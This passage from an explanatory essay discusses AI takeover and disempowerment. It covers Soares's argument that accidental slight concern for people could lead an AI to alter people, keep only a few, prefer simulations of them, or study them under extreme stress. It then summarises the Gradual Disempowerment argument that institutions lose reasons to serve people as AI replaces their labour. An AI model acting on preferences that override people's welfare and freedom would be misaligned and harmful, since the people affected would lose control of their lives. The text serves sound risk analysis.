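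Soares also replies that slight concern for people, picked up by accident in training, may not be concern for their welfare as they understand it. People who liked some things about wolves eventually bred pugs, which many people adore but often have trouble breathing. A system that liked something about people might keep a few, change them to suit its taste, or prefer simulations of them. It might also have slight preferences that were bad for people, such as curiosity about how they behave under extreme stress.

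The calculation shows that acting on enough concern of the right kind could take very little of the system's resources, but it doesn't show that training would produce that concern. A developer who wanted to rely on slight concern would have to give the system a stable concern for actual people that included their freedom to run their own lives. This may be easier than giving it a complete set of human values, but developers can't yet be sure of achieving either.

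### Losing influence without a conflict

People could also lose control of their future without any AI system turning against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to take people's wishes into account.

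Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. It has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work, and a general strike would be a serious threat. If most of its revenue later comes from a few companies that run AI systems, a strike will hardly matter, but the government will have to avoid offending those companies. If machines also do the work of police officers and soldiers, the government won't need people's cooperation to stay in power.

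Each step could make sense for whoever takes it. A company that keeps its human managers may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster. A government that insists on human judgement may fall behind a rival. Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to change, since AI systems could write more of what people read and become their companions. Changes in one area could speed up the others. For example, companies that no longer needed human staff could spend their profits lobbying against laws that protect workers.

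This possibility doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, because it doesn't require any system to seek power. Systems that faithfully obeyed their owners could still produce it if the owners were competing with each other. Alignment would help if everybody had a loyal and highly capable AI adviser that could warn them what was happening. But a warning wouldn't solve the coordination problem, because a manager may know that every company is handing over too many decisions and still be unable to stop first without losing ground to competitors.

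People who lose their jobs don't necessarily lose their influence. Retired people in democracies do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and governments are careful about cutting their pensions. However, workers also have reasons to support retired people, who include their parents, and most workers expect to retire one day. If hardly anyone worked, people would have only their votes and property to rely on, and would need institutions to keep respecting both. They could vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds, as Alaska does with some of its oil revenue. Such a system would be much easier to establish while governments still needed people's labour.
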